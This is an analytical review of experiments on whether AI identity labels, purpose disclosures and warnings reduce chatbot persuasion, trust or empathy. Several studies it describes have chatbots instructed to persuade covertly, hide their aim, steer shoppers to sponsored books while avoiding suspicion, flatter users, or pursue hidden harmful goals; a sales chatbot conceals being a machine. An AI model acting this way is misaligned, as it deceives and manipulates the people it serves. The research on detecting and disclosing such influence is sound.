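Credibility is a judgement about a text or its author, while persuasion is a change in what the reader thinks about the subject. Researchers measure credibility by asking people how accurate or trustworthy a text is. They measure persuasion by comparing people's opinions before and after reading the text, or the opinions of people who read it with those of people who did not. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people's ratings of political messages poorly predict which ones will change minds.

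One reason is that a reader can often assess an argument without trusting whoever made it. The message about college athletes included a figure for college sports revenue in 2019, $18.9 billion. A reader who learns that an AI wrote the message may rate it as less accurate because she thinks one of its figures could be wrong. But she may still find it unfair that the players receive no salary, since even half that sum would be a lot of money.

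Images are different, because a photograph is evidence only if it came from a camera. A picture of a flooded street gives people no reason to believe in the flood once they know that an AI made it. Wittenberg and colleagues, in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. Labels can also matter more in games and emotional support, where people may care for its own sake whether they are dealing with a person or an AI.

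Another reason is that a label's effect on persuasion may be too small for these experiments to detect. The accuracy penalty that Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found was about 4 per cent of the scale. If a label had the same effect on a message from the Gallegos experiment, lowering its accuracy rating from 64 to 60 out of 100, and persuasion fell in proportion, the message would move people by about 8.8 points instead of 9.4. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 1,500 participants so that they could detect a difference of 3 points. To detect 0.6 points with the same reliability, they would have needed about 37,500.

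A label may therefore reduce trust noticeably and persuasion only slightly, and existing experiments may be large enough to detect only the change in trust. A loss of half a point hardly matters for a single reader, but Gallegos and colleagues point out that small effects could matter across a large population or in a close election.

The evidence that AI labels can change trust without changing persuasion is weaker than it first appears. In the Gallegos experiment, labels changed neither trust nor persuasion. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found a change in trust without a change in support, but they asked about support only once, after everyone had read the article. Comparing the labelled and unlabelled versions therefore cannot show whether the article persuaded anyone, and if it did not, there was no persuasion for the label to reduce. They also placed the label at the end of the article,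 and older research suggests that a warning works less well after people have taken in the arguments.

### When a label is not news

If a label does nothing to people who already know that they are dealing with an AI, then:

average effect of the label = share of people who learn something from it × effect on those people

Without a label, 31 per cent of participants in the Gallegos experiment thought an AI had written the message, 39 per cent thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. At most about 64 in every 100 people therefore learned something from the AI label. The label could have reduced the average shift by as much as 1.7 points, which would mean a reduction of about 2.7 points among those 64, more than a quarter of the message's effect. The experiment rules out a large effect on this group, but less firmly than it does for participants overall.

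In other experiments, the label tells hardly anyone something new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no detectable effect of an identity label alone, but nearly all their participants knew about the chatbot anyway. Even if the label had made the few others immune to persuasion, average persuasion would barely have changed. In the debate study, a label would have been news to about one in four of GPT-4's opponents. It would have been news to nearly everyone in Yan and colleagues' groups, where participants could hardly tell the AI members from the humans.

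The experiments with a human label are a better guide to what happens when people are deceived. Gallegos and colleagues found a small difference in favour of the human label that may be due to chance, Boissin and colleagues found none, and Ballot and colleagues found a large one. The deception also varied, from a line above a short text to a supposed journalist who made typing errors.

In all three experiments, the researchers told people about the AI at the start, so they did not test what happens when someone finds out halfway through that the sympathetic journalist is a program. That person might decide that the arguments were good anyway, or feel tricked and reject them all. Salvi and colleagues revealed the opponent's identity after the debate, but they had already asked for people's final opinions, so they could not see whether the news changed those opinions.

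The comparison that matters most depends on how common labels become. Gallegos and colleagues argue that a labelling rule should be judged against unlabelled text, because human writing would still be unlabelled. That is reasonable while most AI text is also unlabelled. But if readers come to expect labels on AI text, they may infer that a person wrote any text without one. An unlabelled AI message would then gain any advantage a human author has, which could nearly double its effect by Ballot and colleagues' estimate.

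## Experiments that reveal the AI's purpose or bias

An identity label doesn't reveal what someone has set the AI up to do. Researchers have also tested notices that disclose this purpose or only warn that the AI may be biased. Some removed half or more of the AI's influence, while others had no detectable effect.

### A chatbot that came with its instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made the most direct comparison, testing no notice, a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, and a disclosure of its purpose. The chatbot argued for one of 60 British policy proposals, which the researchers chose because an AI had been good at winning support for them in an earlier experiment. They instructed the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal, and presented the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy.

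Both notices appeared on a card that people had to keep open for at least ten seconds before the chat, and shorter versions appeared on banners during it. On the identity card, people read that they were about to talk to "an AI chatbot, not a person". On the purpose card, they also read that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", along with the policy it would argue for and its instructions.

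Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, by 13.1 with the identity label and by 6.3 with the purpose disclosure. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the researchers estimate that the purpose disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with either other group. Given the margin of error, the disclosure removed between about a third and three-quarters of the chatbot's effect. The equivalence test described earlier ruled out a large effect of the identity label.

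Nearly everyone in all three groups knew that they were talking to an AI, so the purpose disclosure cannot have worked by revealing that. It did increase persuasion knowledge, measured by how strongly people agreed that their partner had been trying to persuade them and that they could tell how. People who saw the purpose disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw only the identity label. But people who saw no notice averaged about 4.6, so many of them also suspected that their partner was trying to persuade them. Part of the benefit may have come from knowing at the start what others worked out during the conversation.

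People who saw the purpose disclosure also reported arguing more against the chatbot in their heads. They answered these questions after giving their final opinion, so some may have remembered arguing because they had not changed their minds. Their chat messages do not have this problem, and 15.5 per cent of people in this group used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" while chatting, about twice the share in the other groups. Anger hardly rose, though, so the results fit the persuasion knowledge model better than reactance.

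About 79 per cent of the group remembered the purpose disclosure. If it affected only those people, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points, which would leave roughly a third of the chatbot's effect. The disclosure revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim all at once, so the researchers cannot tell which part mattered. People who saw it also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for using them, so they may have been reacting to the secrecy as much as to the aim.

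### Labels on sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues tested a disclosure that looks more like those on shopping sites. Each time a shopper asked for a book, the chatbot retrieved the five closest matches from the catalogue, and the researchers' software randomly marked one as sponsored. A fifth of the 2,012 participants used an ordinary search engine instead. The table gives the results for all five groups.

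| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The persuasive effect was about a sixth smaller with the labels and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers ran the labelled and unlabelled versions as separate studies two weeks apart. Because they did not randomly assign people between the two, differences between the groups of volunteers could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the labels and warning.

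Labels can also give a persuader a new argument. In the labelled group, the chatbot sometimes presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of quality. Similarly, advisers in Cain's research gave more exaggerated advice after disclosing a conflict of interest.

After choosing, people could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, though most people in every group preferred the dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the one that had seen the labels. Even those people may have learned something new from the explanation, such as how hard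 the chatbot had been trying to persuade them. But the researchers also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which could itself have made people reconsider.

### What the detection score measures

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people who had read that the chatbot would promote some books, and could see which ones, had a detection score of only 35.1 per cent. About 60 per cent of this group scored zero because they answered no when the researchers asked whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. Those who answered yes named the right books 87 per cent of the time. Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two in three of the group failed to identify the promoted books, but the answers to the bias question explain the low score more simply.

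A shopper who knows that some books are sponsored may not call it bias when the chatbot recommends them, just as few people would call a shop window biased. The labelled group's score is therefore weak evidence of whether people saw the labels. The other groups' scores are also doubtful, because some people may have guessed that the chatbot was promoting a book and thought this normal. Conversely, nearly 12 per cent of people using the search engine reported bias, but they were hardly better than chance at naming the sponsored books. The researchers did not ask whether the chatbot had affected people's choices, so they did not measure influence awareness.

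Subtlety made the influence harder to spot but also weaker. The ordinary persuasive chatbot was told never to reveal its aim and encouraged to push hard. The subtle one was also told to avoid suspicion. It wrote on average 29 more words about a sponsored book than about the alternatives, compared with 67 more for the ordinary one, and was much less likely to describe the alternatives flatly. Subtlety removed about 60 per cent of the extra sales that persuasion had produced, so a company would have to give up some influence to avoid notice, at least with these models and instructions. The subtle chatbot still persuaded about 14 more people in every hundred to choose a sponsored book, and people did not report bias significantly more often than when a chatbot merely listed those books first.

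### A warning about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic (flattering) chatbot, which was instructed to treat their behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". A quarter of them saw no notice, and another quarter saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also said that this can harm relationships and well-being.

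The plain AI label made no detectable difference. Both warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The contrast in the title is sharper than the results support. The more severe warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a warning did not meaningfully help only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Three of the four tests of the two flattery warnings were inconclusive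 by this standard. The researchers could rule out such an improvement only for the more severe warning's effect on people's willingness to make amends.

The experiment also had no group that used a non-flattering chatbot. The researchers relied on earlier work to show that this kind of flattery affects people, so the size of its effect in these conversations is unknown. If the effect was small, the reduction would have been hard to detect even if a warning had halved it.

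The researchers suggest three reasons the warnings might have failed, but they tested none of them. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change. People may have assumed the warnings applied to others, as research on the bias blind spot would suggest. Or the warnings may have made people more comfortable relying on the chatbot because they felt they understood it.

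### Warnings that reduced persuasion

A general warning worked much better in political conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Before the chat, some participants read that AI models can make mistakes, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by an estimated 46 per cent.

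The estimate depends partly on how the researchers averaged their results. The warnings reduced the shift in opinion by about 2 points out of 100, compared with an average shift of 8.4 points in the unwarned groups. That is a reduction of about a quarter rather than a half, although the two averages weight the topics differently. Some of the shift may also have occurred because extreme answers tend to become milder when people answer again, since the chatbot nearly always argued against people's starting opinion. If so, the percentages understate the share of real persuasion that the warnings removed.

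In the second experiment, a third group read the general warning and also learned whether the chatbot would try to make them agree or disagree. The general warning alone reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the fuller one by 3.5, which was not a significant difference. Based on the reported test, the extra detail could have had any effect from doubling the warning's benefit to cancelling most of it.

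DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warned people about political bias instead of persuasion. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example about rent control or trade deficits, and ChatGPT argued against it for three rounds. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from that party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. These participants wrote longer messages and argued back more, but were not clearly more dismissive. A milder version without the picture reduced persuasion by 23 per cent. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a notice that AI models have biases, in no particular direction, which their makers try to correct.

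The largest reduction came from an interface that exposed the chatbot's tactics as it used them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice on everyday matters, such as managing money, from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky decisions. After the third reply, half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply, and people could click to see the manipulative words, the tactic and the hidden aim. Belief in the harmful claim rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the interface and by 3.3 with it, a reduction of 78 per cent.

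People could benefit without confronting the chatbot. About 40 per cent of the messages from those using the interface showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. The notice came after three replies, so a disclosure can help even when the persuasion has already begun. But the interface displayed a full report on the manipulation at the end of the chat, and the researchers asked for people's opinions again straight afterwards, so some people may have answered more cautiously than they would have a day later.

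The interface could identify the tactics only because the chatbot wrote down its plan before each reply and the researchers could read those plans. When they tried an AI model that saw only the conversation, it agreed with human judges about the tactics barely more often than expected by chance. So an outside company could not yet add the same protection to someone else's chatbot.

### How far the results conflict

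| Setting | What people learned | Where the AI pushed them | Reduction in its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy chats | The AI's exact aim and instructions | Towards a policy, whatever they thought of it | About half |
| Political chats | People can prompt an AI to persuade; for some, also which way | Mostly away from their own view | About half |
| Economic beliefs | ChatGPT favours the other party | Away from their own view | 28% |
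| Everyday advice | The AI's tactics and hidden aims | Towards claims they leaned against | 78% |
| Book shopping | The chatbot promotes some books, and which | Towards one of five matches | About a sixth, not significant |
| Personal conflicts | The AI may agree with people who are wrong | Towards their own side | None detected |

The results may conflict partly because the estimates are imprecise. The shopping data are compatible with a reduction as large as the 28 per cent that DiGiuseppe and Robison found, and most of the tests of the flattery warnings were inconclusive. But if the shopping labels had halved the chatbot's effect, the researchers would likely have detected it. The warnings about slanted writing assistants also had no detectable benefit, so the difference between the results is probably real.

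### General warnings, product labels and exact instructions

More detailed disclosures might work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested part of this idea by comparing an identity label with a full purpose disclosure, and found a large difference. But detail alone does not explain all the results, because a general warning worked in political chats and failed with flattery and autocomplete. In a political argument, the chatbot's side becomes obvious within a message or two, so people who know that it may be trying to persuade them can tell which view it is promoting. The influence is harder to recognize when a writer sees one plausible suggestion at a time or a chatbot agrees with the user. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same warning in both kinds of setting.

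The labels showed which books were sponsored but not that the persuasive chatbot also talked down the others, which may have been the more important thing to disclose. The chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives far more often than to the sponsored books. Of the tactics that Salvi and colleagues measured, this one had the strongest statistical association with people choosing a sponsored book. A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label can discount the chatbot's praise for that book, but nothing on the other four reveals that the chatbot has undersold them. The researchers similarly suggest that the label marked a product's status without making the chatbot's arguments recognisable as persuasion. They did not test a label that explained the tactic. Smith and colleagues' interface did explain tactics, but they tested its tags, explanations and summary only in combination.

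### Having a view to defend

People may make better use of a warning when the AI argues against their views. Someone who opposes a policy already has objections to it and wants to find fault with the chatbot's case, and the warning gives her a reason to do so. Someone choosing a novel has no position to defend, and someone whose chatbot takes her side in a quarrel would have to argue against herself to make use of the warning.

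The political experiments fit this account, but none tested it properly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report no evidence that their disclosure's effect varied with people's initial support, but the tests they report cover only anger and counterarguing, and do not show whether the disclosure protected opponents of a policy more than supporters. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their warning worked about equally well for strong and weak partisans, which is surprising if loyalty made people resist. The advice experiment also fits this explanation poorly, because its participants chose from topics on which they had reported little certainty, yet they benefited more than anyone else.

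### Opinions and choices

The disclosures that clearly worked reduced changes in opinion, whereas the book labels were tested on whether they changed a choice. Only Smith and colleagues separately measured an opinion and something close to a choice, by asking people whether they planned to act on the chatbot's advice. Their interface lowered this intention by 0.52 standard deviations, about the same as its effect on belief. This is some evidence that disclosures affect more than opinions, but people can state an intention in a survey without acting on it. Orchinik and Rand included a decision about which of two charities should receive 100 dollars, but they combined it with four opinion questions and did not report its result separately.

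Book buyers also had little reason to resist. The sponsored book was picked at random from five close matches to their request, so on average it should have suited them as well as the others. A shopper could believe the warning and still reasonably take the book that sounded best. She might be more careful if the sponsored product were an expensive loan.

Opinion surveys may exaggerate the benefit of a disclosure. People who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their minds, and who then rate the same policy again, can show their independence by repeating their earlier answer. The book buyers had no earlier answer to repeat. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking for opinions weeks later in an apparently unrelated survey, but none of these experiments did. Nor did any of them test the same disclosure on both an opinion and a purchase, so it remains a conjecture that disclosure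 affects opinions and choices differently.

### Resisting an AI that is right

A smaller shift in opinion is an improvement only if the AI was misleading people. The chatbot in the advice experiment was doing so, because the researchers had given it a harmful aim. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot had instructions to stay truthful and argued for the view of most academic economists. Of the people who got no warning, 34 per cent gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22 per cent of those who got the stronger warning.

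That warning worked even when it was inaccurate. Democrats read that ChatGPT's training data favoured Republican sources, and Republicans read that it favoured Democratic ones, so at least one group was misinformed, but the warning reduced persuasion in both. Someone could therefore try to make people disregard a chatbot, even when it is correct, by accusing it of favouring the other side.

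## Games and emotional support: when being told changes the outcome

In most of the persuasion experiments, a label that only identified the AI made little detectable difference. Such a label can matter more when people have to trust a partner or want comfort. Researchers have studied trust mainly through games. Two of the best-known experiments predate today's chatbots and used simple programs that could make moves but not talk.

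### Trusting a partner in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. But two players who cooperate for 50 rounds end with 150 points each, while two who always defect end with 50. Each player therefore has good reason to cooperate as long as she trusts the other to do the same.

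Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of this game online. About half played against another person and half against a bot. Within each half, the researchers told some people the truth about their partner and told the rest that a bot was a person or that a person was a bot. This separates the effect of how bots play from the effect of believing that the partner is a bot.

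The bots used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives an occasional lapse and punishes prolonged defection. People cooperated 46 per cent of the time with bots and 41 per cent with humans, mostly because cooperation between humans declined during the game, while the bots kept it steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. If that gap was the same for real bots, people cooperated about 51 per cent of the time with a disguised bot and 41 per cent with a disclosed one, so the bots outperformed humans only when people mistook them for humans.

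People might cooperate less with a bot because they expect it to defect, or because they feel less bound to repay its cooperation. The opening moves are weak evidence for the second explanation. On the first move, before anyone had seen how the partner played, the label made no significant difference. On the next two moves, people cooperated less with a supposed bot whatever it had done so far, even if it had cooperated every time. The evidence is weak because the estimate for the first move is so imprecise that the label could have mattered as much then as it did on the third.

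Part of the ten-point gap may also come from how the algorithm, S++, responded to people's reluctance to cooperate. S++ lowers its target payoff when it earns less, and a lower target makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Its target fell further when people knew it was a bot.

The researchers tried to remove the penalty by telling another 190 people that they were playing a bot, and that the data suggested they would do better to treat it like a human. These people cooperated no more than others who knew they faced a bot. The researchers had told them that they might be making a mistake but not what it was, and they could also see that defecting sometimes worked to their advantage.

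In this game, knowing about the AI weakened an influence that was probably good for people, since those who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (correlation 0.58). The researchers therefore asked whether people might agree in advance to let some bots hide that they are bots.

### Hidden bots in a colouring game

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, used a game in which nobody gains by letting the others down. They placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Every player chose green, orange or purple, and could see only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner they succeeded.

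Groups often got stuck. Each player might have the best colour available given her neighbours' choices, yet two players still clashed and neither could fix it alone. Someone then had to make things temporarily worse so that others could rearrange their colours.

In most groups, the researchers replaced three players with bots and did not tell the others. The bots normally chose whichever colour was least common among their neighbours, but some picked at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The most helpful bots sat in the three best-connected positions and picked at random 10 per cent of the time. The median solution time was 103.1 seconds in the 20 groups with these bots, compared with 232.4 seconds in 30 all-human groups.

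The bots also changed how people played with one another, including people with no direct link to a bot. The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours, although a little randomness helped the group. Players seem to have noticed the odd moves without realising that the moves were useful.

Shirado and Christakis tested nine combinations of randomness and position, and only this one clearly beat the all-human groups (p = 0.015). The result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, so the true benefit may be smaller than 129 seconds.

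In a follow-up with 340 more people, Shirado and Christakis told players about the bots and marked each bot with a "B". Solution times did not differ significantly from those of groups that had the same bots but didn't know it. They conclude that the bots help even when people know about them.

Knowing may make no difference, but the experiment was too small to show this. All 17 people in a group finish at the same moment, so 340 people provide only 20 solution times. These times vary widely. The middle half of the uninformed groups with the same bots took between 49.5 and 170.1 seconds. The informed groups took 153.4 seconds, about 50 seconds longer than the uninformed ones. If the informed groups' times varied as much, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the delay runs from roughly −10 to 110 seconds. Knowing about the bots may therefore not have slowed the groups at all, or it may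 have cancelled out most of the time the bots saved them. The researchers would probably have needed well over a hundred groups of each kind to rule out a delay of even 30 seconds.

If there was a delay, the label may not have caused it. The researchers ran the follow-up separately, using the one type of bot that had clearly helped before. When a type is chosen for its good results, those results are often partly luck, so it might have done worse the next time even if nobody had known about it.

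### Why the label might matter in one game and not the other

In the colouring game, everybody earns more when the group finishes sooner, so a player who learns that her neighbour is a bot has little reason to suspect its motives and cannot gain by exploiting it. In the prisoner's dilemma, either player can gain by exploiting the other, so her choice can depend on whether she thinks a machine can be trusted or deserves fair treatment.

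That is a plausible explanation of the two results, but the experiments differed in other ways too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the label described a person's only partner, whereas the bots in the colouring game filled three of 20 positions. The colouring experiment also did not rule out a sizeable effect of the label, so the two results may differ less than they appear to.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) offers a more recent, partial test. The experiment used a public goods game, in which people again do better individually by letting others cooperate. Each group contained three people and a bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token put in returned only 0.375 of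 a token to the player who gave it but gained the group half a token. The researchers told some groups that the bot was human and others that it was an AI.

The 236 participants gave only 0.4 tokens less in groups with an acknowledged AI, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. People typically gave about 40 tokens, so the label is unlikely to have reduced contributions by more than about a tenth. Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that people would give less, as they should have if a label matters whenever people can exploit one another.

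This is better evidence of a negligible effect than the colouring experiment, because the researchers ran an equivalence test. They concluded that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens, a limit they had not registered in advance. Their analysis also treated people in the same group as independent, although all three were reacting to the same totals. If group members' contributions had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about −4.4 to 3.6 tokens and the result would still pass the test, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would narrowly fail.

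The result may reflect the design of this game more than people's trust in AI. Players saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the AI had done. The researchers programmed some bots to give everything, some to match the group's average and some to give nothing, but this made no significant difference to what people gave. If people do not respond to a partner who contributes nothing, they are unlikely to respond to a label on that partner. A player also could not exploit only the AI, because any tokens she held back also reduced what the two other people in her group earned. Mutzner and colleagues accept that labels might matter more if players could see each member's contribution.

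*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a wider review, also reports mixed results. It found that people cooperate less when they know they are dealing with bots. A few hidden bots that always cooperate can increase cooperation among the people around them, while in one experiment groups with identifiable bots did no better than all-human groups. But in one case hidden bots made no difference, while a bot that openly advised players to link up with cooperators and drop defectors succeeded.

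Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, write that studies have repeatedly found people cooperate less with partners they know are machines, but conclude that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. They suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate and still feel less obliged to cooperate in return. If so, reassuring people about how a bot behaves might not help. The suggestion also fits an experiment that Mutzner and colleagues describe, in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. The gap closed only when players could both reward and punish one another. In a recent prisoner's dilemma experiment, however, cooperation did not differ significantly between human and AI partners, so the drop in cooperation that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found does not always appear, even in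 the same game.

### The same words from an AI

Someone who describes a painful experience may want to know that another person has understood it and cares. Labeling the reply as AI-written can take that away, even if the wording stays the same.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations and received replies written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply. Those people found the reply more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

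In one of these studies, people shared a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for the reply. Believing that a human wrote it raised their ratings of its empathy by 0.34 standard deviations and their sense of shared warmth and trust by 0.43. The difference in empathy ratings means that a randomly chosen person who believed the reply came from a human would rate it higher than someone from the other group about 60 per cent of the time.

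The result has held up in at least one small replication. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, used a newer AI model and 272 people, and found differences of 0.47 and 0.37 standard deviations. Both groups, including the people who knew an AI had written to them, rated the replies above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average.

These ratings may partly reflect what people believe about AI. Someone who is sure that a program cannot feel anything might refuse to call its reply empathic, yet be just as comforted as if they thought a person had written it. This doesn't easily explain why people's own feelings also differed in the studies by Rubin and colleagues. But people reported those feelings moments after reading one message, so they are weak evidence of whether the label matters to someone who relies on a chatbot for months.

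Rubin and colleagues also found that people who were told a human wrote the reply, but suspected that an AI had helped, felt less empathy and support from it. Their suspicion may have made the reply feel less supportive, or a reply that felt cold may have made them suspicious. Zhao did not find a significant link, but that study had far fewer participants.

### Better wording, worse label

Telling people that a reply came from an AI can roughly cancel the advantage of its better wording. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied both the real author and the stated one. People described a complex situation they were dealing with, received a reply and rated how well the responder had understood them. They felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when the reply was labeled as AI. With accurate labels, people felt about equally heard by humans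 and AI, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found something similar when they measured closeness between strangers. German students took turns with a partner answering personal questions. They thought the exchange was live, but either a person or a language model had written the partner's answers beforehand. Afterwards, students who believed their partner was human rated their closeness at 4.17 on a nine-step scale, compared with 3.72 for those who believed it was an AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

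Much of that gap probably existed before the personal questions began, when students had exchanged only basic details such as their names and subjects. At that point, closeness was already nearly 0.3 steps lower under the AI label. It then grew by about 1.0 step under the AI label and 1.2 under the human label, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare only the final ratings, because the label could already have affected the earlier ones.

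When students believed that their partner was human, the AI's answers to the personal questions produced more closeness than real people's answers did, with average ratings of 4.48 and 3.85. Based on the reported averages, both ratings fell to about 3.7 when students were told that their partner was an AI. The AI's answers revealed more personal details, but those details were made up. A confession may bring people closer partly because they believe it is true and was hard to make. If so, students who were told they were talking to an AI had good reason to value its confessions less. However, the larger fall for the AI's answers was not statistically significant, so the label may have affected both kinds of answer equally.

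### When it matters who is there

In most of these results, identity matters when the value of a move or a sentence depends on a motive, feeling or experience behind it that people cannot observe. A player who cooperates is more reassuring if she will also feel bound to cooperate next time. "I'm so sorry" means more from someone who can be sorry. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) similarly point out that the ability to feel and care makes support effective, and that people see AI as lacking it. By contrast, a colour that resolves a clash does so whoever chose it, and a reader can often judge an argument without knowing who made it.

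Differences within single studies support this better than comparisons between a game and a conversation. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings. Zhao found a significant penalty for those two aspects of empathy and a smaller, non-significant one for understanding. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that an AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and of reliability by 0.28, but did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand. Readers can judge clarity from the text alone but have to take reliability partly on trust. Advice attributed to a human working with an AI was rated no better than advice attributed to an AI alone.

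Some findings do not fit the idea that the label matters more when people depend on their partner's intentions. The public goods game involved trust, yet the label made almost no difference, perhaps because players could not see what the AI did. In the health experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the label seemed to matter a good deal even though people were debating facts. Suspicion about the AI's motives might explain that, but it is easy to suggest a hidden motive after seeing the result. A fair test would use the same label on the same people and vary only how much they depended on the partner's intentions.

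People can also respond emotionally to words without believing there is any feeling behind them. Fogg and Nass's players enjoyed a computer's praise even though they knew the praise was meaningless. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) repeatedly let participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond to an upsetting situation, and always labelled the response truthfully. In three studies with imagined situations, participants chose the human between 57 and 62 per cent of the time. Yet they rated the AI's responses as more empathic, and felt more comforted and cared for by them.

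The label may still have lowered the AI's ratings. The researchers never hid it, so people might have rated the same AI responses even higher if they had thought them human. The AI's lead also depended on who wrote the human responses. In the first two studies, undergraduate research assistants wrote them, and the AI led by between 0.8 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers used responses selected for their quality, some written by trained crisis responders, the lead shrank to about 0.2 points.

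## Evidence from AI in ordinary use

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far had agreed to take part in a study, often for pay, and had a reason to stay until the end. In ordinary use, someone who gets a sales call from a chatbot can hang up. People may also have their own money at stake, and may deal with the same AI every day for months. Field studies can capture these conditions, but they seldom record what people noticed.

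### A chatbot that sold loans

The best-known field experiment on disclosure predates ChatGPT. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and three colleagues describe sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Leeuwis writes in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* that these customers had good repayment records, and that the callers gave them 24 hours to accept a loan renewal on special terms.

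The researchers randomly assigned customers to one of the company's best callers, one of its worst, or a voice chatbot. The chatbot either never disclosed that it was a machine, or did so at the start of the call, at the end, or once the customer had decided. When it disclosed nothing, it sold about as well as the best callers and four times as well as the worst. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by 79.7 per cent.

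No identity label in the persuasion experiments had an effect this large. The disclosure probably had more effect here because it was new information to almost all customers and because they could leave. According to Leeuwis, 97 per cent of customers had not recognised the chatbot as a machine.

### Hanging up and saying no

More than 56 per cent of customers hung up after the chatbot identified itself at the start. They avoided the sales talk but did not resist it, because they never heard it. Laboratory experiments mostly measure effects on people who keep listening.

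As a rough calculation, suppose that 20 in every 100 customers would have bought a renewal from the undisclosed chatbot, and only 4 do with disclosure, so the company loses 16 sales. If the 56 who hang up before hearing the offer were as likely to buy as anyone else, they account for about 11 of the lost sales. The 44 who stay would have bought about 9 renewals and now buy 4, so disclosure also roughly halves sales among people who hear the offer.

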